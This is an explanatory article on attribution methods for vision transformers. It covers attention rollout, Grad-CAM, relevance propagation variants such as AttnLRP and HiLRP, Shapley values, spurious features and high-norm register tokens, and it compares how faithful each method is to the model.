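# Attributing vision transformer predictions to image regions, and how far the attributions can be trusted

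## Vision transformers, image regions and attribution maps

A vision transformer is a neural network that classifies an image by cutting it into small squares, turning each square into a vector, and passing information among the vectors until one of them contains enough to identify what the image shows. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) introduced the design, which changes the transformer used in language models as little as possible. With enough training images, the vision transformer matched or beat the best convolutional networks, which had been the standard in computer vision.

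The model outputs a label without a reason for it. Post-hoc attribution methods try to explain the prediction by scoring how much each part of the image contributed to it, without changing the trained model. The scores are usually shown as a heatmap over the image. A heatmap can be judged on whether it falls on the object, whether it reflects what the model used, and whether a person could use it to find a hidden flaw. These are separate questions, and evidence about one often doesn't answer the others.

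### From pixels to a prediction

The vision transformer ViT-B/16 ("B" for the base size, "16" for the patch width) cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. Each patch is 16 by 16 pixels and holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns these values into a vector of 768 numbers, the patch's token, and the model adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position in the grid. The model then puts a class token in front of the patch tokens, so 197 tokens enter the network. The class token belongs to no patch and starts out the same for every image.

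Twelve layers follow, and each has two steps. The second step is a small network that works on every token separately, so all exchange between tokens happens in the first, self-attention. Here each token produces three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The model compares the query $q_i$ of token $i$ with the key $k_j$ of every token $j$, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses the weights to sum the value vectors $u_j$:

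$$A_{ij} = \underset{j}{\mathrm{softmax}}\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, u_j$$

$D_h$ is the length of a query or key, 64 in this model. Each layer runs twelve such "heads" in parallel and adds their combined output to each token's existing vector. After the last layer, a linear classifier takes only the class token as input and outputs a score for every class, including "boat".

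This mixing makes the model hard to explain region by region. At the input, the token for the tip of the mast describes only the 256 pixels in its patch. After one layer, it can contain information from every other patch. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far across the image the attention heads gather information. They found that some heads in the lowest layers span most of the image while others stay local, and that the distance grows with depth. In a late layer, the token at the mast's position may therefore carry a good deal of information about the hull and the lake. Assigning that token's importance to the mast assumes that the token still represents its own patch.

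In the last layer the assumption fails outright. Since the classifier reads only the class token, the patch tokens that leave that layer have no influence on the prediction at all. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, ran into this when they applied a method that needs gradients at the patch tokens: the gradient there was zero, and they had to tap the network one step earlier. (Several newer designs have no class token, and some methods that depend on one do not apply to them.)

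Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, warn against using the attention weights themselves as attributions, because attention is one component in a long sequence of nonlinear operations. A large weight $A_{ij}$ means that much of token $j$'s value vector went into the sum, but it doesn't show what that vector contained by that layer, or whether it raised or lowered the score for "boat".

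### What an attribution map is

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes an attribution method in general terms as one that takes a model and an input and returns one number per feature, dividing the credit or blame for a single prediction among the features. An attribution map displays these numbers over the image. Each map is specific to one image and one class, so the same photograph can have different maps for "boat" and "aeroplane". Many methods allow negative scores, which mark evidence against the class. In some methods, the scores also add up to the output they explain, a property called conservation.

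The features can be pixels, patches or superpixels. The photograph has 50,176 pixels, which allows a detailed map, but hardly any pixel matters on its own. The model takes in the photograph as 196 patches, but a patch on the waterline contains both hull and lake. A superpixel is an irregular region of adjacent pixels with similar colour or texture. It can follow the edge of the sail, but it then cuts across the patch grid.

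An attribution map depends not only on the choice of unit but also on what the image is compared with and what it means for a feature to be absent. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. As a result, methods disagree in practice. In a comparison of six methods on four tasks that Sarpong and Commey cite, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. An attribution also doesn't automatically give a causal effect, that is, how the prediction would change if someone intervened on the feature in the world. Interpreting it that way requires further assumptions about how the data arose.

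### Faithfulness and localisation

The many available attribution maps can be judged by their faithfulness and localisation. Faithfulness is how accurately a map shows what the model used. Localisation is how much of the map falls within a region that people have marked, such as the outline of the boat. Localisation is easily mistaken for faithfulness because we expect a sensible model to use the boat.

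Some image classifiers rely on an object's surroundings rather than the object itself. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) compared two classifiers, neither of them a vision transformer, on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of photographs with 20 classes of object. One was a deep convolutional network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older technique that pools statistics of small local patterns over the whole image and passes them to a linear classifier. Their average precision on boats was fairly close, at 77.2% for the network and 70.9% for the Fisher classifier. The researchers then made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the output score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, to the pixels. The network's heatmaps highlighted the boats, while the Fisher classifier's highlighted the water underneath.

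A heatmap is not evidence of its own accuracy, so Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, tested both classifiers on a picture of a shipwreck on land. The outline of the wreck still counted as evidence for "boat" in the network, whereas the evidence in the Fisher classifier was strongly against "boat" and its prediction was "aeroplane". One picture is a weak test, but the result is consistent with the heatmaps.

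A faithful map of the Fisher classifier's prediction for the sailing boat photograph would therefore highlight the lake. A localisation test would count that map as a failure and give a better score to one that traced the hull and sail, even though that map would misrepresent what the model relied on. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, make the same point about a car that a model recognises by the road. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, trace the problem to the design of the test, which compares the map with the image and the label but not with the model.

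When a map looks odd, either the attribution method has failed or the model has a flaw, and Mucsányi and colleagues point out that nobody can tell which from that map alone. Bach and colleagues used the marked boxes to judge the models. They divided the average relevance outside the object's box by the average relevance inside it, and took a high ratio as a sign that the classifier relied on context. Localisation tests use similar arithmetic to judge the attribution method. Using it to judge the model instead works only if the map is already trustworthy.

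### Shapley values

Whether a map is faithful depends on how we define a region's contribution. One definition is the leave-one-out score, which is how far the prediction falls when the region is removed. This score is misleading when two regions carry the same information, because removing one still leaves that information in the other.

Suppose a model can recognise the photograph by either the boat (region A) or the water (region B). The value function v gives the model's output for "boat" when only the listed regions remain. Let v(none) = 0, v(A) = 0.8, v(B) = 0.8 and v(A and B) = 0.9. Removing either region lowers the output only from 0.9 to 0.8, because the other region is still there. Each leave-one-out score is therefore 0.1, and someone who saw only those scores would think that neither region mattered much.

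The Shapley value, from a 1953 paper on game theory, also measures what a region adds when others are missing. A region's Shapley value is the average increase in the output when that region is added, taken over all the orders in which the regions can be added one at a time.

| | Boat (A) | Water (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in output, A added first | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Rise in output, B added first | 0.1 | 0.8 |
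| Shapley value (average) | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Leave-one-out score | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For $d$ regions the general formula, in the form that Covert and colleagues use, is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d} \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, i} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1} \big( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big)$$

The sum runs over every set $S$ of regions that leaves out region $i$, and $|S|$ is the number of regions in the set. The bracket is what $i$ adds to $S$. Dividing by the binomial coefficient, which is the number of sets of the same size as $S$, gives each size equal weight, from the empty set to the set of all the other regions.

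This formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms. Efficiency requires the values to add up to v(all) − v(none), here 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.9, whereas the leave-one-out scores add up to 0.2. Symmetry requires two regions that contribute equally to every set to receive equal credit. The dummy axiom requires a region that never changes the output to receive zero. Additivity requires that if one value function is the sum of two others, its Shapley values are the sums of theirs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved a version for feature attribution that relies largely on a consistency condition, which requires that a feature's score not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every context.

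One limitation of Shapley values, despite their uniqueness, is that a single number per region doesn't show how regions work together. If the model in the example instead needed both boat and water, with v(A) = v(B) = 0 and v(A and B) still 0.9, the Shapley values would again be 0.45 each, though this time the leave-one-out scores would differ, at 0.9 each. Measures of interaction between pairs of regions can distinguish the two cases. shapiq's *Explaining a Vision Transformer*, a worked example for an open-source software library, computes both Shapley values and interactions for a model that divides the image into nine large patches.

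The larger difficulty is the value function. Most models cannot take an image with a hole in it, so one has to fill the gap with flat grey, a blur, or samples from other images. The model may react to the filler itself, an error called missingness bias. Even with a perfect filler, one must choose between two ways of removing a region. To remove the lake from a picture of a boat, one can replace it without considering what usually appears with boats, or one can average the model's predictions over images that contain this boat, most of which would have water in them. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches are guaranteed to agree only when the features are independent of each other, and boats and water are not. The axioms apply to any value function, so they are no basis for choosing one.

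With 196 patches, the exact Shapley formula sums over about 10⁵⁹ sets of patches, so every practical method either estimates the values or uses fewer, larger regions. The Owen value, a variant for regions arranged in groups, requires fewer sets because it includes or leaves out each group as a whole, except the group containing the region being scored.

### Measures for checking a map

Four measures recur in the literature, and two of them test a map against the model's behaviour. A deletion curve plots the probability of the class as pixels are removed from the image, starting with the highest-scoring. If the map gives the highest scores to the pixels the model relies on, the probability falls fast, so a small area under the curve is good. An insertion curve starts from an empty or heavily blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order. The probability should then rise fast, so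 a large area is good. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the pair as measures that need no human annotation, but acknowledged that the filler used in place of missing pixels can affect the prediction. For example, the classifier may label an oval patch of the image on a plain background as a balloon.

The other two compare the map with human annotations. Intersection over union first turns the map into a region, for instance by keeping every pixel above a threshold. It then divides the area where this region and the marked object overlap by the total area the two cover, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no overlap. The evaluator chooses the threshold, and this choice affects the score. In one well-known evaluation that Mucsányi and colleagues describe, the threshold was 20% of the map's highest value, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a success.

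The pointing game tests only the highest-scoring pixel in an attribution map. The map scores a hit if that pixel falls on the object, and accuracy is the share of attempts that are hits. Zhang and colleagues (2016) devised the game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* to compare methods with little processing of the maps. A map can score a hit without covering the whole object, and a large object in the middle of the picture is easy to hit by luck.

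### Spurious features

A spurious feature correlates with the label in the data but is irrelevant to the task. Water in photographs of boats is an example, since a boat on a trailer is still a boat. Ordinary training does not discourage a model from relying on such a feature, and ordinary testing does not expose this reliance, because the test photographs usually come from the same source and contain the same correlation.

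The Fisher vector classifier also relied on a photographer's copyright mark to recognise some horses. Its average precision on horses was 80.5%, close to the deep network's 81.6%, but its heatmaps highlighted the bottom left corner of the picture, where Lapuschkin and colleagues found the mark. About a fifth of the horse images in the benchmark carried one, which nobody had noticed when the benchmark was put together. Cutting the mark out of a horse picture stopped the classifier from recognising the horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a sports car made the classifier label the picture "horse". These edits are much better evidence than the heatmap alone, but the researchers used the heatmap to work out what to edit.

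The main reason to look for spurious features with region maps is that a map may draw attention to a feature nobody has thought of, sometimes from a single image. Someone who already suspects the copyright mark can test for it directly. Researchers call a model that succeeds by relying on spurious features a "Clever Hans", after a horse that appeared to understand questions but was reading the questioners' faces (*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, 2024).

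People can also look at the maps and miss the flaw. The deep network, which had done well on boats and horses, also relied on a shortcut. Its designers had padded the images to make them square, and the padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue, which the network had learned to treat as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand. They found it only after running a clustering algorithm over the heatmaps of the whole dataset, and they then confirmed that a different style of padding strongly changed the network's output.

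## Tracing a prediction back through the network: from attention rollout to HiLRP

Some methods make an attribution map by following the model's computation backwards, from the class score to the patches. They remove nothing from the image, so they need no filler, and they usually take only one or two passes through the network. Tracing the computation is hard because the tokens mix in every layer. Attention rollout, the simplest of these methods, traces the mixing through the attention weights alone. Later methods also account for which class the map should explain, for the parts of the network outside attention, and for newer designs that don't keep a fixed grid of patches.

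### Attention rollout

By the last layer, the tokens have already mixed in eleven earlier layers, so the class token's attention weights there do not map directly to image regions. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed attention rollout in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* to trace these weights back to the input.

The method first averages each layer's attention weights over the heads. Each layer adds its output to a token's existing vector instead of replacing it, and rollout represents this by assuming that the token keeps half of its content and takes the other half from attention. It then multiplies the matrices of successive layers:

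$$\hat A_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_\ell + I), \qquad T_\ell = \hat A_\ell\, T_{\ell-1}, \qquad T_0 = I$$

Row $i$ of $A_\ell$ contains token $i$'s attention weights over all tokens in layer $\ell$, and $I$ is the identity matrix. Each entry of $T_\ell$ sums the weights of all paths from one input patch to one token in layer $\ell$, where the weight of a path is the product of the weights of its steps. The class token's row of $T_\ell$ after the last layer is the attribution map.

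Take a model with two layers and three tokens: the class token, one patch of boat and one patch of water. Suppose the first-layer matrix $\hat A_1$ is as follows.

| Receiving token | From class token | From boat | From water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Boat | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Water | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

According to rollout, the boat token is now 60% boat and 40% water. In the second layer only the class token's row matters, because the classifier takes only that token as input. Suppose that the class token gives a weight of 0.2 to itself, 0.8 to the boat token and 0 to the water token. Mixing in the identity matrix turns these weights into 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the class token's row of the rollout is

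$$0.6\,(0.8,\ 0.1,\ 0.1) + 0.4\,(0,\ 0.6,\ 0.4) + 0\,(0,\ 0.1,\ 0.9) = (0.48,\ 0.30,\ 0.22)$$

The boat patch scores 0.30 and the water patch 0.22, even though the class token had zero attention weight on the water token in the last layer. Most of the water patch's score (0.16) came through the boat token.

This calculation doesn't take the class into account, so the maps for "aeroplane" and "boat" would be identical, as Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) point out in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. The scores also can't be negative, so evidence against a class looks the same as evidence for it.

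Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on text, not images. They trained a small six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural, and measured each word's importance by blanking it out. Across 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation with these importance scores averaged 0.29 for the class token's attention in the last layer and 0.71 for rollout. The gain was much smaller in a larger language model for classifying sentiment, where they used gradients as the reference and the correlation was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. Abnar and Zuidema advise caution because the method makes many simplifying assumptions. It ignores what the value vectors contain and everything that happens outside attention. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) still uses the method, but interprets the result as describing how attention spreads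 information, not how the tokens' vectors change.

### Making the map depend on the class

Grad-CAM, a method from convolutional networks, brings in the class through the gradient, which measures how much the class score would change if a number inside the network changed slightly. In ViT-B/16, taking the $k$-th of the 768 numbers in every patch token and arranging the results on the 14 by 14 grid gives a feature map $F^k$. Grad-CAM weights each feature map by its average gradient and adds them up. Nishankar and colleagues give this version for tokens in *Does Explainability Transfer?*:

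$$M = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k F^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial F^k_{ij}}$$

Here $y_c$ is the score for class $c$, $Z$ is the number of grid positions, and ReLU sets negative values to zero.

Chefer and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to the last attention layer because the gradient is zero at the patch tokens that leave the last layer. They used the class token's attention to the patches as the feature maps, which gives one map per head, or 12 maps instead of 768. Two papers that report "Grad-CAM" results for the same vision transformer may therefore have calculated different things. Both versions use a single late layer and assume that a token there still represents its own patch.

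The method that Chefer and colleagues propose combines gradients with layer-wise relevance propagation, the technique behind the boat and water heatmaps of Bach and colleagues. For a layer that computes weighted sums of its inputs $a_j$ with weights $w_{ij}$, the basic rule for passing relevance $R$ backwards is

$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{w_{ij}\,a_j}{\sum_{j'} w_{ij'}\,a_{j'}}\, R_i$$

If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to an output of 4, and that output has a relevance of 1, the inputs receive 0.75 and 0.25.

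Two operations in a transformer cause problems for this rule. The first adds a layer's output to the token's existing vector. If the two numbers being added are 101 and −100, their sum is 1, and a relevance of 1 splits into shares of 101 and −100. The total is still correct, but the shares are very large and can grow further in the next layer. The second operation multiplies attention weights by value vectors. The rule can assign the full relevance to each factor, so the total doubles. Chefer and colleagues rescale the shares after both operations so that they stay bounded and add up to the relevance that came in. In the example, the shares become about 0.50 each.

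Relevance and gradient then meet at the attention weights:

$$\bar A_\ell = I + \underset{\text{heads}}{\mathrm{mean}}\big(\nabla A_\ell \odot R_\ell\big)^{+}, \qquad C = \bar A_L\,\bar A_{L-1}\cdots \bar A_1$$

Here $\nabla A_\ell$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the attention weights in layer $\ell$, and $R_\ell$ is the relevance of those weights. The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication, and the plus sign means that negative results are replaced with zero. The last step is the same matrix product as in rollout, except that the weights depend on the class.

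Chefer and colleagues tested a ViT-base model on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They masked pixels from the highest score downwards and averaged the model's accuracy as more of the image was masked. Accuracy averaged 17.0% with their maps, 20.1% with rollout and 34.1% with Grad-CAM (lower is better). Mean intersection over union with object masks was 62.0%, 55.4% and 40.8% respectively (higher is better). Grad-CAM therefore did worse than rollout on both measures, although its maps depended on the class and rollout's did not. When they used only the last layer's matrix instead of the chain, the results were nearly as good, at 18.0% and 59.9%. Most of the improvement thus came from weighting attention by relevance and gradient.

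The final scores no longer add up to the class score, although the relevance did as it was propagated back through the network. Multiplying by the gradient changes the scale, and removing negative values discards evidence against the class.

### AttnLRP

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) dropped the chain of attention matrices and returned to pure relevance propagation. It started from *XAI for Transformers* (2022), which had identified attention heads and LayerNorm as the main causes of unreliable explanations. LayerNorm rescales each token's vector to a standard mean and spread. The 2022 method, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights and LayerNorm's scale factor as constants, so no relevance passes through the calculations that produced them. AttnLRP instead gives the attention weights their own propagation rule.

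The rule for softmax, the function that turns the query–key comparisons $x_i$ into attention weights $s_i$, comes from a linear approximation at the actual input:

$$R_i^{\text{in}} = x_i\Big(R_i - s_i\sum_j R_j\Big)$$

Such an approximation has a constant remainder that does not come from any input. For example, softmax over $N$ tokens gives each one a weight of $1/N$ even when all the comparisons are zero. AttnLRP assigns some of the relevance to this remainder. Several earlier methods assigned all of it to the inputs, which can make the scores numerically unstable.

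For a product of two numbers that both depend on the image, each factor receives half the relevance. This is also the Shapley value of each factor when the baseline is zero, because neither produces anything without the other. Applied to the product of attention weights $A_{ji}$ and value vectors $u_i$, the rule for an attention weight is

$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}\,u_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\,R_{jp}$$

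where $O_{jp}$ is the $p$-th number in the output for token $j$ and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The 2 in the denominator removes the doubling that Chefer and colleagues had dealt with by rescaling.

For LayerNorm, AttnLRP passes relevance straight through the division by the spread by treating the scale factor as fixed, as CP-LRP does. An ordinary linear approximation would lose almost all the relevance here. Scaling all the inputs to the division by the same factor doesn't change its output, so the products of inputs and gradients add up to zero.

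Vision transformers needed one more change. Their gradients are noisy, so Achtibat and colleagues counted positive weights more heavily than negative ones in the linear layers. A parameter called γ sets how much more. To measure faithfulness, they removed regions in order of relevance, once from the most relevant and once from the least relevant, and took the area between the two curves. For ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, the results were:

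| Method | Area between curves (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.01 |
| Grad-CAM on the last attention layer | 0.27 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 |
| CP-LRP without the γ-rule | 2.53 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 2.60 |
| KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values | 4.71 |
| CP-LRP with the γ-rule | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP with the γ-rule | 6.19 |

Nearly all the gain over the 2022 method came from the γ-rule, which raised CP-LRP from 2.53 to 6.06. The new rules for attention added only 0.13, although they made a larger difference in some language models. Achtibat and colleagues left out Chefer and colleagues' original method because it was numerically unstable in preliminary tests. "Rollout weighted by gradients" is a later, simpler version of that method. Achtibat and colleagues also say that accurate maps for vision transformers still require adjusting γ.

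According to *Revisiting LRP*, earlier versions of relevance propagation for transformers also ignored the position vector that the model adds to each patch at the start. They lost the relevance that belonged to this vector, which violates conservation.

### HiLRP: one rule for each kind of arithmetic

AttnLRP's rules cover the original vision transformer, in which the same patch tokens pass through every layer. Many newer models are hierarchical, merging neighbouring tokens between stages so that the grid becomes coarser with depth. They also change attention. Swin restricts it to small windows that shift from layer to layer, PVT shrinks the grid of keys and values before computing attention, and MaxViT alternates between local and global attention. EfficientViT replaces softmax with a linear calculation that takes less compute. Rollout can't follow a class token through these models, and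 AttnLRP has no rules for merging or the other new steps.

Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, start from the requirement that relevance keep the same total in every layer:

$$\sum_k R_k^{[1]} = \sum_k R_k^{[2]} = \cdots = \sum_k R_k^{[L]} = y_c$$

Here $R_k^{[\ell]}$ is the part of the class score $y_c$ attributed to the $k$-th number in layer $\ell$, and $L$ is the last layer. If this conservation equation holds down to the pixels, a map can show that the boat contributed 7 of the 10 points in a class score and the water 3. Without conservation, a map ranks the regions, but the size of a region's score has no fixed meaning.

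Writing new rules for every architecture would be slow. But the models above differ mainly in how they arrange their operations, and Nishankar and colleagues found that four types of operation cover the attention and merging steps in all of them.

| Type | Examples | How relevance passes back |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | Projections to queries, keys and values; patch merging | In proportion to each input's contribution |
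| Bilinear mixing | Queries times keys; attention weights times values | Hold one factor fixed and send everything through the other |
| Normalisation or gating | Softmax, LayerNorm | Hold the denominator or gate fixed |
| Reindexing | Splitting tokens into windows, shifting windows | Copy each score back to its original position |

If every step preserves the total relevance, any sequence of steps does too. To cover a new model, one only needs to assign each of its modules to a type. A model that mixes tokens differently, such as a state-space model with its step-by-step recurrence, needs a fifth rule, but the other four stay the same. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) also aims to cover many architectures. Its method, DynamicLRP, attaches relevance rules to the individual operations that deep learning software records to compute gradients.

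Patch merging shows how the approach works. The model takes a 2 by 2 block of tokens with $d$ numbers each, joins them into one vector $a$ of length $4d$, and multiplies this vector by a learned matrix $W$ to produce a single new token. HiLRP passes relevance back with

$$R_p = \sum_o \frac{z_{po}}{\varepsilon + \sum_q z_{qo}}\,R_o, \qquad z_{po} = a_p\,W^{+}_{op}$$

Here $z_{po}$ is the contribution of entry $p$ of the joined vector to number $o$ in the new token, computed with $W^{+}$, which is $W$ with its negative weights set to zero. The sum over $q$ runs over all $4d$ entries. For example, suppose the four tokens are the single numbers 2, 1, 1 and 0, with weights 0.3, 0.2, −0.5 and 0.4. The positive contributions are 0.6, 0.2, 0 and 0, so a relevance of 1 splits into 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0. Each entry of the joined vector comes from a known patch, so its share of the relevance goes back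 to that patch.

The same rule applies to the step that shrinks the grid in PVT and EfficientViT and to the step that first turns pixels into tokens, because both are linear maps of a small neighbourhood. The software uses a softer version of the rule with γ = 0.25, which keeps the negative weights and multiplies the positive ones by 1.25.

For attention, HiLRP returns to CP-LRP's approach of holding the attention weights fixed and sending all the relevance through the value vectors. In a test by Nishankar and colleagues, fixed attention weights retained 0.82 of the relevance, compared with 0.29 for AttnLRP's softmax rule. However, with fixed weights, a patch gets no relevance for directing the class token's attention to other patches. AttnLRP also localised better on the original ViT-B, scoring 0.78 in the pointing game against 0.70 for HiLRP.

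### Maps with the wrong total

One can still run AttnLRP on a hierarchical model without rules for merging and similar steps by using ordinary gradients for those steps. Nishankar and colleagues did this for five models, with 100 images for each. They recorded the share of pointing-game attempts that hit the object. They also divided the sum of the pixel scores by the class score, which should give 1.

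| Model | AttnLRP: hits | AttnLRP: total | HiLRP: hits | HiLRP: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 0.98 | 3.08 | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.84 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.89 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

With AttnLRP, the scores added up to zero in four models and to about three times the class score in the fifth. The zero sums occur because the products of inputs and gradients cancel at normalisation steps that have no rule. The software reports no error. One popular library of vision models defines its own variants of the normalisation layer, and the new rule can fail to apply to them without warning. HiLRP's code therefore checks every normalisation layer and stops if any lacks the rule.

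Most of these maps still had their highest score on the object. The pointing game can't detect an error in the total, because a map with high scores on the boat counts as a hit even if negative scores elsewhere cancel them exactly. On Swin-B, the map whose total was three times too large scored slightly better than HiLRP's.

HiLRP's pixel scores add up to a total far from the class score. Nishankar and colleagues confirmed that the rules conserve relevance almost exactly between tokens in a high-precision reference implementation. In the deployed method, however, the γ-rule in the patch embedding and convolutional layers changes the total before relevance reaches the pixels. On EfficientViT-B1 the pixel scores add up to only 13% of the class score, so it would be a mistake to read each one as the part of the class score its pixel contributed. Conservation also doesn't guarantee faithfulness,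 since a rule that always gave the entire class score to the top left pixel would conserve it perfectly.

It therefore matters whether the maps agree with a measure based on the model's behaviour. Nishankar and colleagues divided 50 images into segments, estimated each segment's Shapley value from 64 random orderings per image, and calculated the rank correlation between these values and each method's scores.

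| Model | HiLRP | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | Saliency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

The last three methods use gradients at the pixels. Saliency takes the gradient's size, SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the image, and Integrated Gradients adds it up along a path from a blank image to the real one. HiLRP agreed with the Shapley values better than these methods did on all three models. It clearly beat Grad-CAM only on EfficientViT, since the differences on Swin and PVT were within the margin of error. A correlation of about 0.5 is moderate, and the Shapley values depend on how one removes a segment. The comparison doesn't include AttnLRP without the missing rules, so it doesn't show whether maps that sum to zero rank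 the segments any worse than HiLRP does. That matters to a user who only wants to find the important regions.

Nishankar and colleagues turned to Shapley values and conservation because Faithfulness Correlation, a common measure of faithfulness, was uninformative. It compares the scores of masked regions with the drop in the class score that masking them causes. Across 118 combinations of model and method, its average ranged from −0.07 to 0.09, while results for individual images typically varied by 0.23. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to the models' robustness, since masking a region often hardly changes the prediction, even when the region scores highly in the map.

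They report several other limits. MobileViT-v2 falls outside the four types because one of its layers normalises over the whole image at once, which makes every position depend on every other and spreads the relevance out. For Swin and PVT, γ affects only the look of the map, but for EfficientViT-B2 it also affects whether the total is reasonable. The theory doesn't determine which value to use. The test images are also easy, with large objects near the centre. A fixed blur in the middle of the frame, which ignores the image, achieved the best average precision and intersection over union.

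HiLRP can start from any number the model computes. Nishankar and colleagues applied it to CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a caption, and found that the animal in the picture received more positive relevance with a matching caption than with "a photo of a car". They present this only as an illustration. Relevance propagation can also start from a concept vector, which produces a concept heatmap.

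### High-norm tokens and registers

Sometimes a map is misleading because of what the model does with its tokens. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) describes bright spots on empty background in the attention maps of several large vision transformers. The spots coincided with a few tokens whose vectors had about ten times the norm (length) of the others. In the largest version of DINOv2, a model that learns from images without labels, 2.4% of tokens had these long vectors. They emerged around layer 15 of 40 and only after a third of the training, and none appeared in the three smallest of the six model sizes. They tended to occur where a patch looked very similar to its neighbours.

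Darcet and colleagues tested what these tokens contain by training linear models on single tokens. The linear models identified a token's position in the image 41.7% of the time for ordinary tokens, but only 22.8% of the time for high-norm tokens. They also reconstructed a patch's pixels less accurately from high-norm tokens. High-norm tokens were much better for identifying what the whole image showed. The linear models correctly named the type of aircraft in 79.1% of photographs from one high-norm token, compared with 17.1% from one ordinary token. For types of car, the figures were 85.2% and 10.8%. Darcet and colleagues infer that the transformer finds patches with little useful information, discards their content, and uses their tokens to store information about the whole image.

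In the photograph of the sailing boat, an attention map might therefore highlight a patch of empty sky because the model attends to the token there, which contains information about the boat. Rollout only partly corrects this misplacement. It traces some of the token's content back to other patches, but it also assumes that every token keeps half of its own content in each layer, which these tokens evidently don't.

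As a remedy, Darcet and colleagues propose giving the model a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch and that it can use for storage instead. They trained three kinds of model with and without registers, and adding registers removed the high-norm patch tokens in all three. Accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed, rising from 84.3% to 84.8% for DINOv2, staying at 84.7% for DeiT-III, and falling from 78.2% to 78.1% for OpenCLIP. They also tested LOST, an algorithm that finds objects without labels, on the PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs. Its score rose from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2 and from 11.7 to 27.1 with DeiT-III, but fell from 38.8 to 37.1 with OpenCLIP. One register was enough to remove the visible spots, though they used four in most experiments.

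Later work has made registers easier to use. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) adds them to a trained model at test time, without retraining, and reports that using more than one makes almost no difference. It suggests that registers may mainly serve to hold the large values. *ViT-5* (2026), an updated vision transformer design, includes four registers by default. Its attention maps are clearer than those of DeiT-III, which the paper credits to the registers and a different way of encoding position.

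A cleaner attention map is easier to read and better for finding objects, but it is still the same for every class and still doesn't account for the value vectors. Registers also remove some information from the map. The class token's attention to a register has no position in the image, so the map omits it.

### DAVE and BiCAM

Two other methods from 2026 address noise and missing negative evidence. DAVE (Wróbel, Gairola et al., 2026) treats each layer as a linear transformation that depends on the image, and discards the part of the gradient that describes how this transformation changes with the image. It then averages the result over 50 slightly shifted, rotated or noisy copies of the image. This suppresses the grid patterns that patches leave in pixel-level attribution maps, but takes about 50 times as much computation as a single pass. On DeiT-III, DAVE scored 65.8% in a version of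 the pointing game, while AttnLRP, the next best method, scored 53.8%.

BiCAM, which Su and Luo (2026) describe in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, combines attention weights, value vectors and gradients over the last two thirds of the layers and keeps the negative scores that Grad-CAM sets to zero. In a picture of an elephant and a zebra, the zebra therefore counts as evidence against "elephant", and the signs reverse for "zebra". BiCAM was slightly more faithful than the best of three rival methods on ImageNet, at 0.382 against 0.369. But its maps depend heavily on how much the attention weights are smoothed. Without smoothing, its intersection over union on PASCAL VOC 2012 fell from 0.37 to about 0.11.

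## Removing a region: the missingness-bias experiment

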